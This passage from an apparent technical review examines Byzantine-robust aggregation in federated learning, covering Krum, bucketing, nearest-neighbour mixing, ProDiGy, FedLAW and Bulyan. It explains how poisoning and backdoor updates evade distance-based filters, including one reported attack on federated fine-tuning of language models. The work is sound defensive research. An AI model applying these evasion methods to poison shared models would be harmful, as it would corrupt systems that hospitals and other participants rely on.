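The robust rules penalised unusual updates, whether they came from small or large hospitals. A heart disease dataset had only four hospitals, too few for Krum, but the median and several other robust rules gave the smallest one the least influence. On the skin and breast cancer data, larger institutions tended to send the more distant updates and lost influence.

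Malkani also trained models without one hospital and tested them on that hospital's patients. In the worst case, on the skin images, accuracy for those patients was 42 points lower than when the hospital took part. All these experiments used linear models, and the breast cancer test data included only 32 deaths, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger networks.

The clients that a filter excludes may also represent particular groups of people. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), Touat and colleagues found that robust methods can remove honest clients with statistically rare data, especially those from minority groups. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) calls clients with skewed data "poor clients" and describes their exclusion as unfair. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which systems undervalue or exclude clients with rare data,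 which reinforces existing inequality. In the seven-client example, the model's error for the two excluded clients rises during training, but Krum's score does not measure this error.

Some fairness methods give clients with high error more weight. This can conflict with filtering, because larger updates are easier to mistake for attacks. *FUSE* (2026) screens updates in this setting and checks whether the screening keeps honest clients with high error. Its server needs 20 trusted labelled examples per class.

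*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking how a client trained instead of how unusual its update is. In the proposed system, Sentinel, protected hardware on each device records the training program's steps and its use of important variables, then signs a report for the server. A client with rare data should pass if it followed the training procedure. However, every client needs the protected hardware, and Sentinel doesn't directly defend against tampering with a device's sensors, so a client can still run the training program correctly on false data.

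## Methods that bring honest vectors closer before filtering

When honest vectors are far apart, the server can average groups of clients' vectors before it runs the filter. Each average reflects several clients' data, so the averages usually differ less than the original vectors do. But the server doesn't know which clients are malicious, so it also averages malicious vectors with honest ones. The two main methods, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, differ in how they choose which vectors to average, and both work with any aggregation rule.

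### Bucketing

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, averages random groups. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It shuffles the n vectors.
2. It cuts the shuffled list into groups, or "buckets", of s vectors each. The last group may be smaller.
3. It averages the vectors in each group.
4. It runs Krum, or another rule, on the averages.

Suppose five honest clients send 1, four honest clients send −1, and one malicious client sends 50. The honest mean is about 0.11, but Krum with f = 1 returns 1. With s = 2, one possible shuffle gives the pairs (1, −1), (1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 50). Their averages are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 24.5, and Krum returns 0. The honest client paired with the attacker loses its influence in this round but will probably have a different partner in the next.

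If the expected squared distance between two honest vectors is at most ρ², the expected squared distance between the averages of two all-honest groups of s vectors is at most ρ²/s. Averaging in pairs therefore halves the limit, and averaging in groups of four cuts it to a quarter.

Averaging clients in groups of s lets one malicious client contaminate its whole group. Up to f of the roughly n/s groups can be contaminated, so the malicious share can rise by a factor of s. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, pairing leaves ten averages. The four malicious clients land in four different pairs in about 69% of shuffles. Krum's condition, 2f + 2 < n, then fails, because 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and n is now the number of averages, also 10.

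Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with suitable groups, Krum's expected squared error is at most of the order of δρ², where δ is the malicious share. The error therefore shrinks as attackers become rarer, which is not true of Krum alone. For Krum, the proof requires δ to be below a quarter and sets the group size s to a quarter divided by δ, rounded down (or slightly less, because the limit is strict). Groups have four members if one client in 20 is malicious, but only one member if four in 20 are, in which case the server doesn't average anything.

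In their experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues used pairs even with five malicious clients out of 25. In one of their attacks, "mimic", all the malicious clients copy the same honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original. On non-IID digit images, pairing raised Krum's accuracy under this attack from 37.3% to 53.2%, but plain averaging reached 92.7%. In the earlier test with rare digits and no attackers, pairing raised Krum's accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3%, still about five points below averaging.

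For practical use, they recommend centred clipping rather than Krum or any other filter. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the aggregate, limits how far each client can pull it, and averages the results. It reached 91.5% under the mimic attack without bucketing.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over many shuffles. In the example above, the server could also draw the pairs (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) and (1, 50). The averages are then 1, 1, −1, −1 and 25.5, and Krum again returns 1 or −1. Attackers can do the most damage in rounds like this.

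### Nearest-neighbour mixing

The alternative that Allouah and colleagues propose involves no chance:

1. For each vector xᵢ, the server finds the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting xᵢ itself.
2. It replaces xᵢ with the average of those vectors, yᵢ.
3. It runs Krum, or another rule, on y₁, …, yₙ.

The server still has n vectors, and the n − f honest vectors are enough to fill each honest client's average. A malicious vector enters that average only if it is at least as close to the client's vector as some honest vector it displaces. The server's computation grows with n²d, as it does for Krum.

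In the previous section's example of spread-out values, five honest clients send −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, with a mean of 1. Two other clients are malicious and f = 2, so each average includes five values.

First, suppose both malicious clients send −100. The five values nearest to any honest client are then the five honest ones, so every honest client's average is 1 and Krum returns exactly the honest mean. Without mixing, −1, 1 and 3 tie for the lowest Krum score, and the tie-break selects −1 if the clients are numbered in increasing order of value.

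Now suppose both malicious clients send −2.

| Value sent | Five nearest values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3, −2, −2, −1, 1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | −1, −2, −2, −3, 1 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 1, −1, 3, −2, −2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 5, −1, −2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5, 3, 1, −1, −2 | 1.2 |
| −2 (malicious, sent twice) | −2, −2, −3, −1, 1 | −1.4 |

Four of the seven averages are −1.4, so Krum returns −1.4. This is slightly better than the −2 it returned without mixing, but the model still moves in the wrong direction. Mixing removed the distant malicious values but only diluted the nearby ones.

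Mixing also does little for an honest minority. In the earlier example with seven honest clients, five sent values near 1 and two sent values near −2. With f = 2, mixing gives each of the five an average of 1.12 and the other two an average of −0.22. Krum then returns 1.12, the same value Multi-Krum returned, and the two unusual clients still have no influence on it. Each average leaves out the f most distant vectors, so a remote group of up to f honest clients can be missing from everyone else's average. With f = 1, the majority's averages include one of the two unusual clients, and Krum returns 0.62, which is closer to the true mean of 0.23.

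### The effect on kappa

Allouah and colleagues proved that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ (its largest possible squared error divided by the honest variance), then the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

The proof compares each honest client's average yᵢ with the honest mean x̄. Both average n − f vectors and share all but at most f of them. The squared distance between yᵢ and x̄ is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from xᵢ to the honest vectors. That average squared distance, averaged again over the honest clients, is twice the honest variance, which gives the factor 8f/(n − f). This factor covers both the remaining spread of the averages and any shift in their mean. Applying the rule to the averages then multiplies the error by at most κ + 1.

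For n = 20 and f = 4, the first factor is 8 × 4/16 = 2. The coefficient proved for Krum\* is 8, so the bound after mixing is 2 × (8 + 1) = 18, which is worse than the bound without mixing. Both figures are upper limits, so mixing doesn't necessarily make Krum less robust, but the theorem gives no reason to use mixing in this case.

| n | f | Bound for Krum alone | Bound for Krum after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
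| 20 | 1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 6.75 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 100 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The bound improves only when fewer than about a tenth of the clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues call their result optimal because κ′ shrinks in proportion to f/n when attackers are rare, as the best possible coefficient does. This claim ignores constant factors.

Their experiments show much larger gains than the theorem guarantees. They trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, and the honest clients sent momentum. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

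| What malicious clients send | Krum | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest mean, shifted by a multiple of the honest standard deviation ("A Little Is Enough") | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| The honest mean, reversed and rescaled ("Fall of Empires") | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Vectors trained on wrong labels | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Their own vectors, reversed (sign flipping) | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
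| A copy of one honest client's vector (mimic) | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

Each figure is the highest accuracy reached at any point in the 800 training steps. A server with no test data couldn't detect that peak and stop there, so the final models may be worse.

Mixing didn't help every rule in every test. Under A Little Is Enough, the geometric median's score fell from 92.0% to 81.3% with mixing, though its worst result over the five attacks rose from 57.9% to 75.3%. The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of the best possible order, yet mixing raised its worst result from 27.5% to 79.0%. Allouah and colleagues' worst-case theory does not predict this improvement, but they suspect that an average-case analysis could explain it.

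### The error that no method can remove

The server can't remove the worst-case error mentioned earlier, no matter how it changes the vectors. This error is of order (f/n)Δ², where Δ² measures the spread of honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this limit, and Allouah and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. Like the argument for the lowest possible κ, their proof uses two situations that the server can't tell apart, but it applies to the trained model instead of a single round.

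In a simple example, 20 clients train a model with one parameter θ, and four of them are malicious. The 16 honest clients behave as if their error were θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. The malicious clients behave as if theirs were (θ − 4)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 4.

In the first situation, the 16 are honest and the four are attackers who pretend to have unusual data. The best model for the honest clients is θ = 0. In the second, the four really have unusual data, and four of the other 16 are attackers who imitate the majority. That leaves 12 honest clients that prefer 0 and four that prefer 4, so the best model for them is θ = 1.

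The server must produce the same model in both situations. The best compromise is θ = 0.5, where the honest gradient has a squared length of 0.25 either way. Any other value is worse in one of the two situations. In the second, Δ² is 3, so the remaining error is Δ²/12. In general, no method can guarantee a squared gradient length below

¼ × f/(n − 2f) × Δ²

More rounds or larger batches do not help, because the attackers behave consistently. The server can identify them no better from their past behaviour than from a single round. It would need information from outside the clients' messages, such as trusted data that represents the honest population.

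For Krum after mixing, the earlier convergence theorem allows 4κ′Δ², which is 72Δ² here. This is 864 times the lower bound of Δ²/12, so a much better method could exist without contradicting that bound.

The bound also doesn't apply when one model fits every honest client's data, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove this only under a strict condition. At every point in training, the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean must be less than 1/(60cδ) times the squared length of that mean, where c is a constant of the aggregation rule and δ is the fraction of malicious clients. With c = 1 and a fifth of the clients malicious, the typical distance of an honest gradient from the mean must be less than about 29% of the mean's length. Clients whose data covers only two digits each are unlikely to meet this condition early in training.

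### Scoring closeness and difference together

The attackers who both sent −2 improved each other's Krum scores by being identical. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) propose ProDiGy, which penalises such similarity. It rewards a client for being close to the others, as Krum does, but lowers its score if its nearest neighbours are suspiciously alike, as FoolsGold does.

The server gives each client two scores:

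1. For the proximity score, it sorts the client's squared distances to the others, ignores the f − 1 smallest and the f largest, and takes one divided by the sum of the rest. Close accomplices therefore can't improve this score directly.
2. For the dissimilarity score, it takes the client and its f − 1 nearest neighbours and divides the standard deviation of their vectors by the length of their mean.

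The method multiplies each client's two scores, discards the f clients with the lowest products, and averages the others, using the products as weights. As written, it needs f to be at least 2, because with f = 1 each client is compared only with itself and every dissimilarity score is zero.

In the seven-client example, both attackers send −2, so each is the other's nearest neighbour. Both get a dissimilarity score of zero, and the server discards them. The attackers can send −2.5 and −1.5 instead. The honest clients that sent −3 and 5 then have the lowest products, so the server discards them and keeps both attackers. Averaging the remaining clients' values still limits the damage.

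Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1. They also added nearest-neighbour mixing to the competing defences to make the comparison harder. The table shows final accuracy in per cent with FedAvg, ten local steps and no momentum.

| Attack | Plain average | Mixing, then Krum | Mixing, then geometric median | ProDiGy |
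|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| A Little Is Enough | 14.5 | 14.1 | 21.0 | 66.1 |
| Fall of Empires, small vectors | 68.2 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 68.3 |
| Fall of Empires, large vectors | 10.0 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 68.1 |
| Wrong labels | 58.8 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| Sign flipping | 10.0 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 61.5 |

Without an attack, mixing largely repairs Krum, bringing it within about a point of averaging. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, Krum with mixing fails almost completely, although it held up reasonably well on the digit images. This setting is harder, with more difficult images and 30% malicious clients. For ten clients, three of them malicious, the bound on κ is about 39 after mixing, compared with 10.5 for Krum alone, so the theory did not guarantee that mixing would help.

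ProDiGy does best where the attackers send nearly identical vectors that are close to the honest ones. It does worse under sign flipping, where each attacker reverses its own vector. The reversed vectors differ from one another as much as honest vectors do, so the dissimilarity score doesn't expose the attackers. In one round that Ergisi and colleagues examined, an attacker was closer to an honest client than another honest client was.

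When clients also used momentum, ProDiGy's accuracy under sign flipping fell to 46.7%, while plain averaging reached 64.0%. Averaging benefits there because the seven honest clients outnumber the three attackers and it never discards an honest vector. ProDiGy's worst accuracy across the attacks was still higher than that of any other defence compared, but the ten-client results include no measure of variation between runs. The method has no robustness proof yet, and it works best with an accurate estimate of f.

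### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, argue that equal weights are part of the problem. After a filter removes some clients, the remaining ones may hold too few examples of some classes, and a plain average of their updates keeps that imbalance. Their method, FedLAW, learns the clients' weights together with the model by minimising

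Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is client i's error and wᵢ its weight. The weights must be non-negative and add up to one. No weight may exceed a limit t, and at most s clients may have a weight above zero. With s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f), the server must exclude exactly f clients and weight the others equally, as Multi-Krum does with m = n − f. A higher t lets the weights vary.

Each update of the model takes two exchanges with the clients:

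1. The server sends out the current model, and the clients return their gradients.
2. The server uses the current weights to compute a trial model and sends this out too. The clients return their errors and gradients at the trial model.
3. The server raises a client's weight if its first gradient agrees with the weighted gradient at the trial model, and lowers it if the client reports a large error. It keeps the s largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the limits, and uses them to update the model.

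Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data and 40% of clients training on wrong labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best method. With more uneven data and 40% of clients sending reversed gradients, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the next best method. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, it only matched the strongest alternatives. The comparison included bucketing but neither nearest-neighbour mixing nor ProDiGy, so it doesn't show which of the newer methods is best.

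The resilience theorem assumes that no malicious vector is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximately enforce by clipping. The theorem's error limit also grows with the differences between honest clients. For n = 20 and f = 4, those differences alone add at least 6Δ to the limit, compared with about 2.8Δ for Krum. The theorem's guarantee is therefore no stronger than Krum's here, even though the method gives better results in practice.

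Learning the weights also creates new risks. A high error lowers a client's weight, so an honest client could lose influence if the model doesn't yet fit its rare data, much as it does under Krum. An attacker can report a false error, which Parsa and colleagues treat in a separate theorem. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds, and in the convergence theory their step size shrinks towards zero. The server may therefore be slow to remove a client that behaves well at first and attacks later. FedLAW also needs the same clients to take part throughout, which suits hospitals or banks better than phones.

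## Harmful vectors that lie inside the honest spread

Krum can select a harmful vector even when all honest clients sample from the same distribution. Sampling noise alone spreads their vectors out, and non-IID data spreads them further. A malicious vector can lie inside that spread, where distance gives no basis for rejecting it. The third premise, that harmful vectors lie outside the honest cluster, can therefore fail on IID data.

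### The empty middle of the honest cluster

Suppose every honest client sends μ plus noise, where μ is the vector they would all send with unlimited data. The noise in each of the d parameters is independent and has standard deviation σ.

As in Krum's original proof, an honest client's vector is then typically σ√d from μ, and two honest clients' vectors are about σ√(2d) apart because their difference contains both clients' noise.

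With d = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.001, each honest client is 1.00 from μ, and any two are 1.41 apart. These distances hardly vary, because each is the square root of a sum of a million squared differences, so no honest client is close to μ. If the model had only one parameter, some honest clients would land close to μ by chance. With a million parameters, every client has some unusual values, and they all add to its distance.

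Now a malicious client sends a vector at distance r from μ. Its displacement is almost perpendicular to each honest client's noise, as two unrelated directions in a million dimensions nearly always are. By Pythagoras, its distance from each honest client is about

√(dσ² + r²)

For r = 0.5, the distance from the malicious vector to each honest client's vector is √1.25, or about 1.12. This is less than the distance between any two honest clients' vectors. The same holds for any r below σ√d, which is 1 here.

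With 20 clients, f = 4 and only one actual attacker, each Krum score uses 14 neighbours. The attacker's vector scores 14 × 1.25 = 17.5 and an honest client's scores 13 × 2 + 1.25 = 27.25, so Krum returns the malicious vector, which is also the medoid.

In a single round, Krum's choice is a good estimate of μ, since the malicious vector is 0.5 away from μ and every honest vector is 1.00 away. The harm builds up over repeated rounds. Honest noise points in a new random direction each round, so over 100 rounds it adds up to a length of about 10, while a malicious displacement of 0.5 that always points the same way adds up to 50. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) argues that a robust aggregation rule alone is insufficient because small shifts within the honest variance accumulate until training diverges.

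Checking parameters individually doesn't help much, because a displacement of 0.5 spread evenly across them changes each by 0.0005, half the standard deviation of the honest noise. Projecting onto the main direction of variation, as Divide-and-Conquer does, also fails here, because the attacker adds only about 0.012 to the variance along the direction of its displacement, while each honest client's noise adds about 0.05 along that client's direction.

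If the noise per parameter stays the same, the room for an attacker grows with √d, so a model with 100 times as many parameters gives an attacker ten times as much room. Real noise is not independent across parameters. The average squared distance between two honest clients is still twice their average squared distance from μ, but individual distances vary more, so an honest client may land near the middle by chance.

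### Measured failures of Krum

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested this weakness on IID data with 51 clients, using malicious vectors that differed from the honest mean by about one standard deviation in each parameter. Relative to a best accuracy of 59.6% on CIFAR-10, making a fifth of the clients malicious reduced accuracy by 66% with Krum (to about 20%), 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging.

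Averaging did best because it diluted the malicious vectors with four times as many honest ones, whereas Krum returned a malicious vector at full strength. A single very large vector would still have ruined the average. With only 5% of clients malicious, Krum's accuracy was a third lower than that of averaging without attackers. Some of that drop may have come from returning a single client's vector, which Krum does even when there is no attack.

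The length of a malicious vector can matter more than its direction. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, the most that Krum's condition allows. The malicious vectors pointed against the honest mean. Krum rejected them when they were long, as it had rejected the "omniscient" attackers in the 2017 experiments, but training with Krum failed when they were short. The coordinate-wise median instead failed against long vectors.

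Xie and colleagues conclude that limiting the distance between the output and the true gradient is not enough, because the output must also point the right way. Their claim that the attack can succeed where the earlier theorems hold can't be right for Krum, since Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience already requires the average output to point along the gradient. With 11 attackers among 25 clients, the original proof needs noise below 1.7% of the gradient's length, and the noise in batches of 50 images is probably far higher. The experiment is still damaging to Krum because it shows how little the guarantee covers in ordinary training.

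A single attacker can also succeed. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained a clothing-image classifier on IID data with ten clients, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker and could not see the other clients' current updates. In one run, Krum chose the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds, and the model's general accuracy collapsed.

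The attacker wanted a model that otherwise worked, so that collapse was a failure. In a second run, the attacker also trained for accuracy on other images and kept its update close to the honest clients' earlier ones. Krum chose the malicious update less often, in 26 of 40 rounds, but the model misclassified the sandal and remained accurate on other images.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and moderately non-IID data. The table gives percentage error rates for a neural network trained on handwritten digits.

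| Rule | No attack | Random vectors | Attack with partial knowledge | Attack with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6 | 6 | 28 | 32 |

The random vectors had the same mean and standard deviation in each parameter as the clients' vectors before the attack, and they did almost no harm. Malicious vectors inside the honest spread therefore do harm only if they keep pushing in a chosen direction. Uneven data doesn't seem to be the main cause of Krum's failure either. As Fang and colleagues made the data more uneven, Krum's error under attack fluctuated, while the other rules' errors rose.

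Choosing the best model from the whole run, instead of the last one, reduced Krum's error only from 75% to 69%. The server could not have detected the problem early and rolled back, because the training error kept falling during the attack.

In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that two malicious clients among seven, with non-IID data, cut language models' accuracy by up to 26% while the distances of their updates overlapped with those of honest updates. The reported results don't include a test of Krum.

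### Why backdoors are harder to see

Each round, honest clients' updates reduce the error on ordinary inputs, and an untargeted attack has to undo that progress. A backdoor changes the output only on inputs that honest clients don't have, such as images with a particular pattern in one corner. Honest gradients therefore do little to correct it directly, so a backdoor needs a smaller displacement than an untargeted attack.

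In their backdoor experiments, Baruch and colleagues limited the displacement to a fifth of a standard deviation per parameter. In the example with a million parameters, such a vector would be at most 0.2 from μ and 1.02 from each honest client. This is close to 1.00, the smallest distance possible without copying the honest noise, so a distance filter would rank the vector as the most normal.

In the attack, 12 of the 51 clients were malicious and used a pattern meant to make the model give every image the same label. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Accuracy was 59.6% without any attack or defence.

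| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Patterned images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 51.9 | 84.3 |

All three defences made the backdoor far more successful than averaging did. Averaging isn't safe either, because with a stronger version of the attack on handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on ordinary digits was still 95.6%.

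Checking accuracy would not have revealed much. On the digits, Krum's accuracy with the weaker backdoor was 95.2%, compared with 96.1% without attack or defence, even though the backdoor worked on every patterned image. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-10, but Baruch and colleagues point out that a server's operator doesn't know what accuracy to expect when training a model for a new task.

A backdoor doesn't require the attacker's vector to be accepted in every round, as the 26 rounds out of 40 show. It may also be confined to a few layers, which makes it even harder to detect by measuring distance over the whole model.

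### Momentum as a remedy

A repeated push is hard to detect in one round but easier over many, because averaging across rounds reduces the honest noise and leaves the push. Krum on its own uses only the current round's vectors. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any training procedure that ignores history will diverge under attacks coordinated across rounds.

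Client momentum supplies the missing history. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each client sends a running average

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

where β is between 0 and 1, and a larger β gives more weight to the past. If the noise in different rounds is independent, the average contains (1 − β)² times the current noise variance, β²(1 − β)² times the previous round's, and so on. In a long run, these terms add up to a fraction (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the variance of one gradient.

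For β = 0.9 the fraction is 1/19. In the example, the honest clients' vectors are then 0.23 from their mean and 0.32 apart. A malicious vector at distance 0.5 from the mean is 0.55 from each of them, so Krum now rejects it as an outlier. An attacker without accomplices has to stay within about 0.23 of the mean instead of 1. Momentum reduces the possible push per round by a factor of more than four but doesn't eliminate it.

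The clients have to compute the running average (momentum) themselves. With plain averaging, the server could do it instead with the same result, because averaging over clients and averaging over time can be done in either order. The order matters with Krum, because if the server applies momentum afterwards, Krum has already selected a vector from the noisy originals.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested client momentum with six defences against the attacks by Baruch and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. They ran each of 736 configurations five times. Wherever an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum raised it again, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%. In the other cases it recovered less, so momentum helps but does not reliably restore the lost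 accuracy.

Momentum helps least where clients' data differs. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) derives a two-part limit on the spread of honest momentum vectors, with one part for sampling noise and one for differences between the clients' gradients. Momentum multiplies the first part by (1 − β)/(1 + β) and leaves the second unchanged. This fits the earlier test on non-IID digits, in which Krum without mixing failed under the A Little Is Enough attack even though honest clients sent momentum.

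Setting β as high as 0.99 reduces the spread to 0.07, but the running average then reflects roughly the last 100 rounds, and the model may have changed a lot in that time. Clients must also take part repeatedly to build up a history, which rules out phones that join only once.

Attackers have adapted to momentum too. Centred clipping can use the previous round's momentum as its starting guess at the aggregate. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that evades this defence. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* raises a more practical objection, that centred clipping requires the variance of the gradients to be known in advance.

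### Larger batches

Larger batches shrink the honest spread without using past gradients. To match momentum with β = 0.9, each client would need batches 19 times as large, and 19 times the computation per gradient. A vector displaced by half the smaller spread is still closer to every honest client's vector than those vectors are to one another, but the attacker can push less each round and the true gradient is easier to distinguish from the noise.

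Extra local steps have a similar effect on IID data. When Fang and colleagues tested the coordinate-wise median, the extra steps made clients' models more alike and reduced the error under attack. With ten local steps, the attack still raised the error rate by more than 30%.

### How much the attacker needs

Defenders of filtering can object that these attacks assume an uncommonly strong attacker, one who sees every honest vector and controls 11 of 25 clients.

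These attacks can work without access to the honest clients' models or data. In Baruch and colleagues' attack, the malicious clients used only their own data, which is enough to estimate the honest mean and spread when the data is IID. In Fang and colleagues' test, Krum's error rose only from 75% to 77% when the attacker could also see the honest clients' models and data. The trimmed mean's error rose more, from 14% to 23%.

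The objection about numbers is stronger, at least for phones. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks became effective once 10% to 15% of clients were malicious. Among a million phones, 10% is 100,000 devices, although an attacker may be able to register fake clients instead of taking over real ones. Among ten hospitals, 10% is one hospital, the same share as in the run where Krum chose the malicious update 34 times out of 40.

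## Why one distance over all layers can miss harm

A malicious vector can differ clearly from the honest ones in one part of the network and still pass the filter, because that part contributes too little to the total distance. This contradicts the fourth premise, that one distance over all d parameters is large for harmful vectors and small for harmless ones. The attacks in the previous section passed by a different route, keeping the whole vector within the spread of the honest ones.

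### Large layers dominate the total

The squared distance between two updates is the sum of the squared distances within the layers:

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = Σₗ ‖uᵢ,ₗ − uⱼ,ₗ‖²

where uᵢ,ₗ is the part of client i's update that belongs to layer l. A layer's share of the total therefore depends on how many parameters it has and how much they vary between clients.

Suppose a network has a dense (fully connected) layer of 1,000,000 parameters and a convolutional layer of 10,000, and the honest noise has standard deviation σ in every parameter. The expected squared distance between two honest clients is 2σ² per parameter, or 2,020,000σ² in total, of which the convolutional layer contributes only 20,000σ². If a malicious client adds 3σ to every convolutional parameter of an otherwise honest vector, it adds 10,000 × 9σ² = 90,000σ² to its expected squared distance from an honest client. That distance rises to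 5.5 times its previous value within the convolutional layer, but by only about 4.5% over the whole vector.

If all honest clients had equally strong, independent noise, a filter could still detect the 4.5% increase, because squared distances between honest clients would vary by only about 0.14%. Real clients are less uniform. An honest client that trains on batches of 45 examples while the others use 50 has noisier gradients, so its expected squared distance to the other honest clients is 5.6% larger than the distance between any two of them. Krum would give this client a worse score than the attacker. Differences between clients' datasets can easily have a larger effect.

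The imbalance is often greater than in this example. In one network that García-Márquez and colleagues used, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer has about 600. If the noise were equal in all layers, shifting all 600 convolutional parameters by 3σ would raise the expected squared distance by less than 0.2%. Unequal noise can offset the imbalance, since a layer with a hundredth of another's parameters contributes as much to the squared distance if its noise is ten times as strong.

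Distance also doesn't measure how the parameters affect the model's output. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input x by 2, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by 3 before passing it to the next layer. For positive x, it contributes 6x. A unit with weights 6 and 1 computes the same function, although (2, 3) and (6, 1) are about 4.5 apart. Changing the weights from (2, 3) to (2, 2) moves them a distance of 1 but reduces the contribution by a third.

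### Bulyan

In the extreme case, the attacker changes a single parameter. In the previous section's example, with a million parameters and σ = 0.001, Krum could select a malicious vector almost 1 away from the centre. If the attacker puts all of that distance into one parameter, that parameter is off by almost a thousand times its normal noise. *Cronus* (2019) describes an attack of this kind on Krum. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault presented the attack together with a remedy, Bulyan.

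Bulyan filters whole vectors and then individual parameters:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the selected vector aside, and repeats this until it has n − 2f vectors.
2. For each parameter separately, it discards 2f of the selected values, the most extreme ones, and averages the rest.

*A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the server can replace Krum in step 1 with another robust rule, such as the medoid.

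Suppose n = 11 and f = 2, so that step 1 selects seven vectors. Five come from honest clients, whose values for one parameter are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. The other two come from malicious clients, which both sent 40. The server trims two values at each end, discarding 0.8, 1.0 and both 40s, and returns the mean of the other three, about 1.27. The honest mean is 1.12, so the attackers still have some influence. But at most f of the selected values are malicious, so any value left after trimming is either honest or lies between two honest values.

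Step 1 may well select malicious vectors, because it leaves only 2f vectors unselected, which is too few to meet Multi-Krum's condition for repeated selection. Bulyan therefore depends on the trimming to limit the damage they do.

Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, which leaves at least three values per parameter after trimming. With 20 clients, it tolerates at most four malicious ones, half as many as Krum. In return, it limits an attacker's leeway in each parameter to the order of 1/√d, according to *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022). In the example with a million parameters, this reduces the error from almost 1 to about 0.001, the size of the normal noise.

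Bulyan also averages several clients' values, which Krum does not. In a comparison in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), Krum and the coordinate-wise median lost the most accuracy when there were no attackers. Bulyan was among the rules that lost the least, and it was also among the most stable under attack.

However, trimming does little against small shifts spread over all parameters. The A Little Is Enough attack uses such shifts, and it roughly halved Bulyan's accuracy in the experiment described earlier. Tripathi and colleagues point out that Bulyan inherits this weakness from trimming and its trouble with non-IID data from Krum.

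### Running the filter on each layer

Layers offer a middle course between whole vectors and single parameters. García-Márquez and colleagues propose Layerwise Cosine Aggregation, which works with Krum and similar rules:

1. The server shortens every update that is longer than the median length.
2. It cuts each update into its layers.
3. It runs the chosen rule on each layer separately, using cosine distance.
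4. It joins the resulting layers into one update.

If a rule with robustness coefficient κ runs on each layer separately, its squared error in a layer is at most κ times the honest variance in that layer. Adding up the layers gives the same overall bound as running the rule on the whole vector, so κ does not change, but the error can no longer be concentrated in one small layer.

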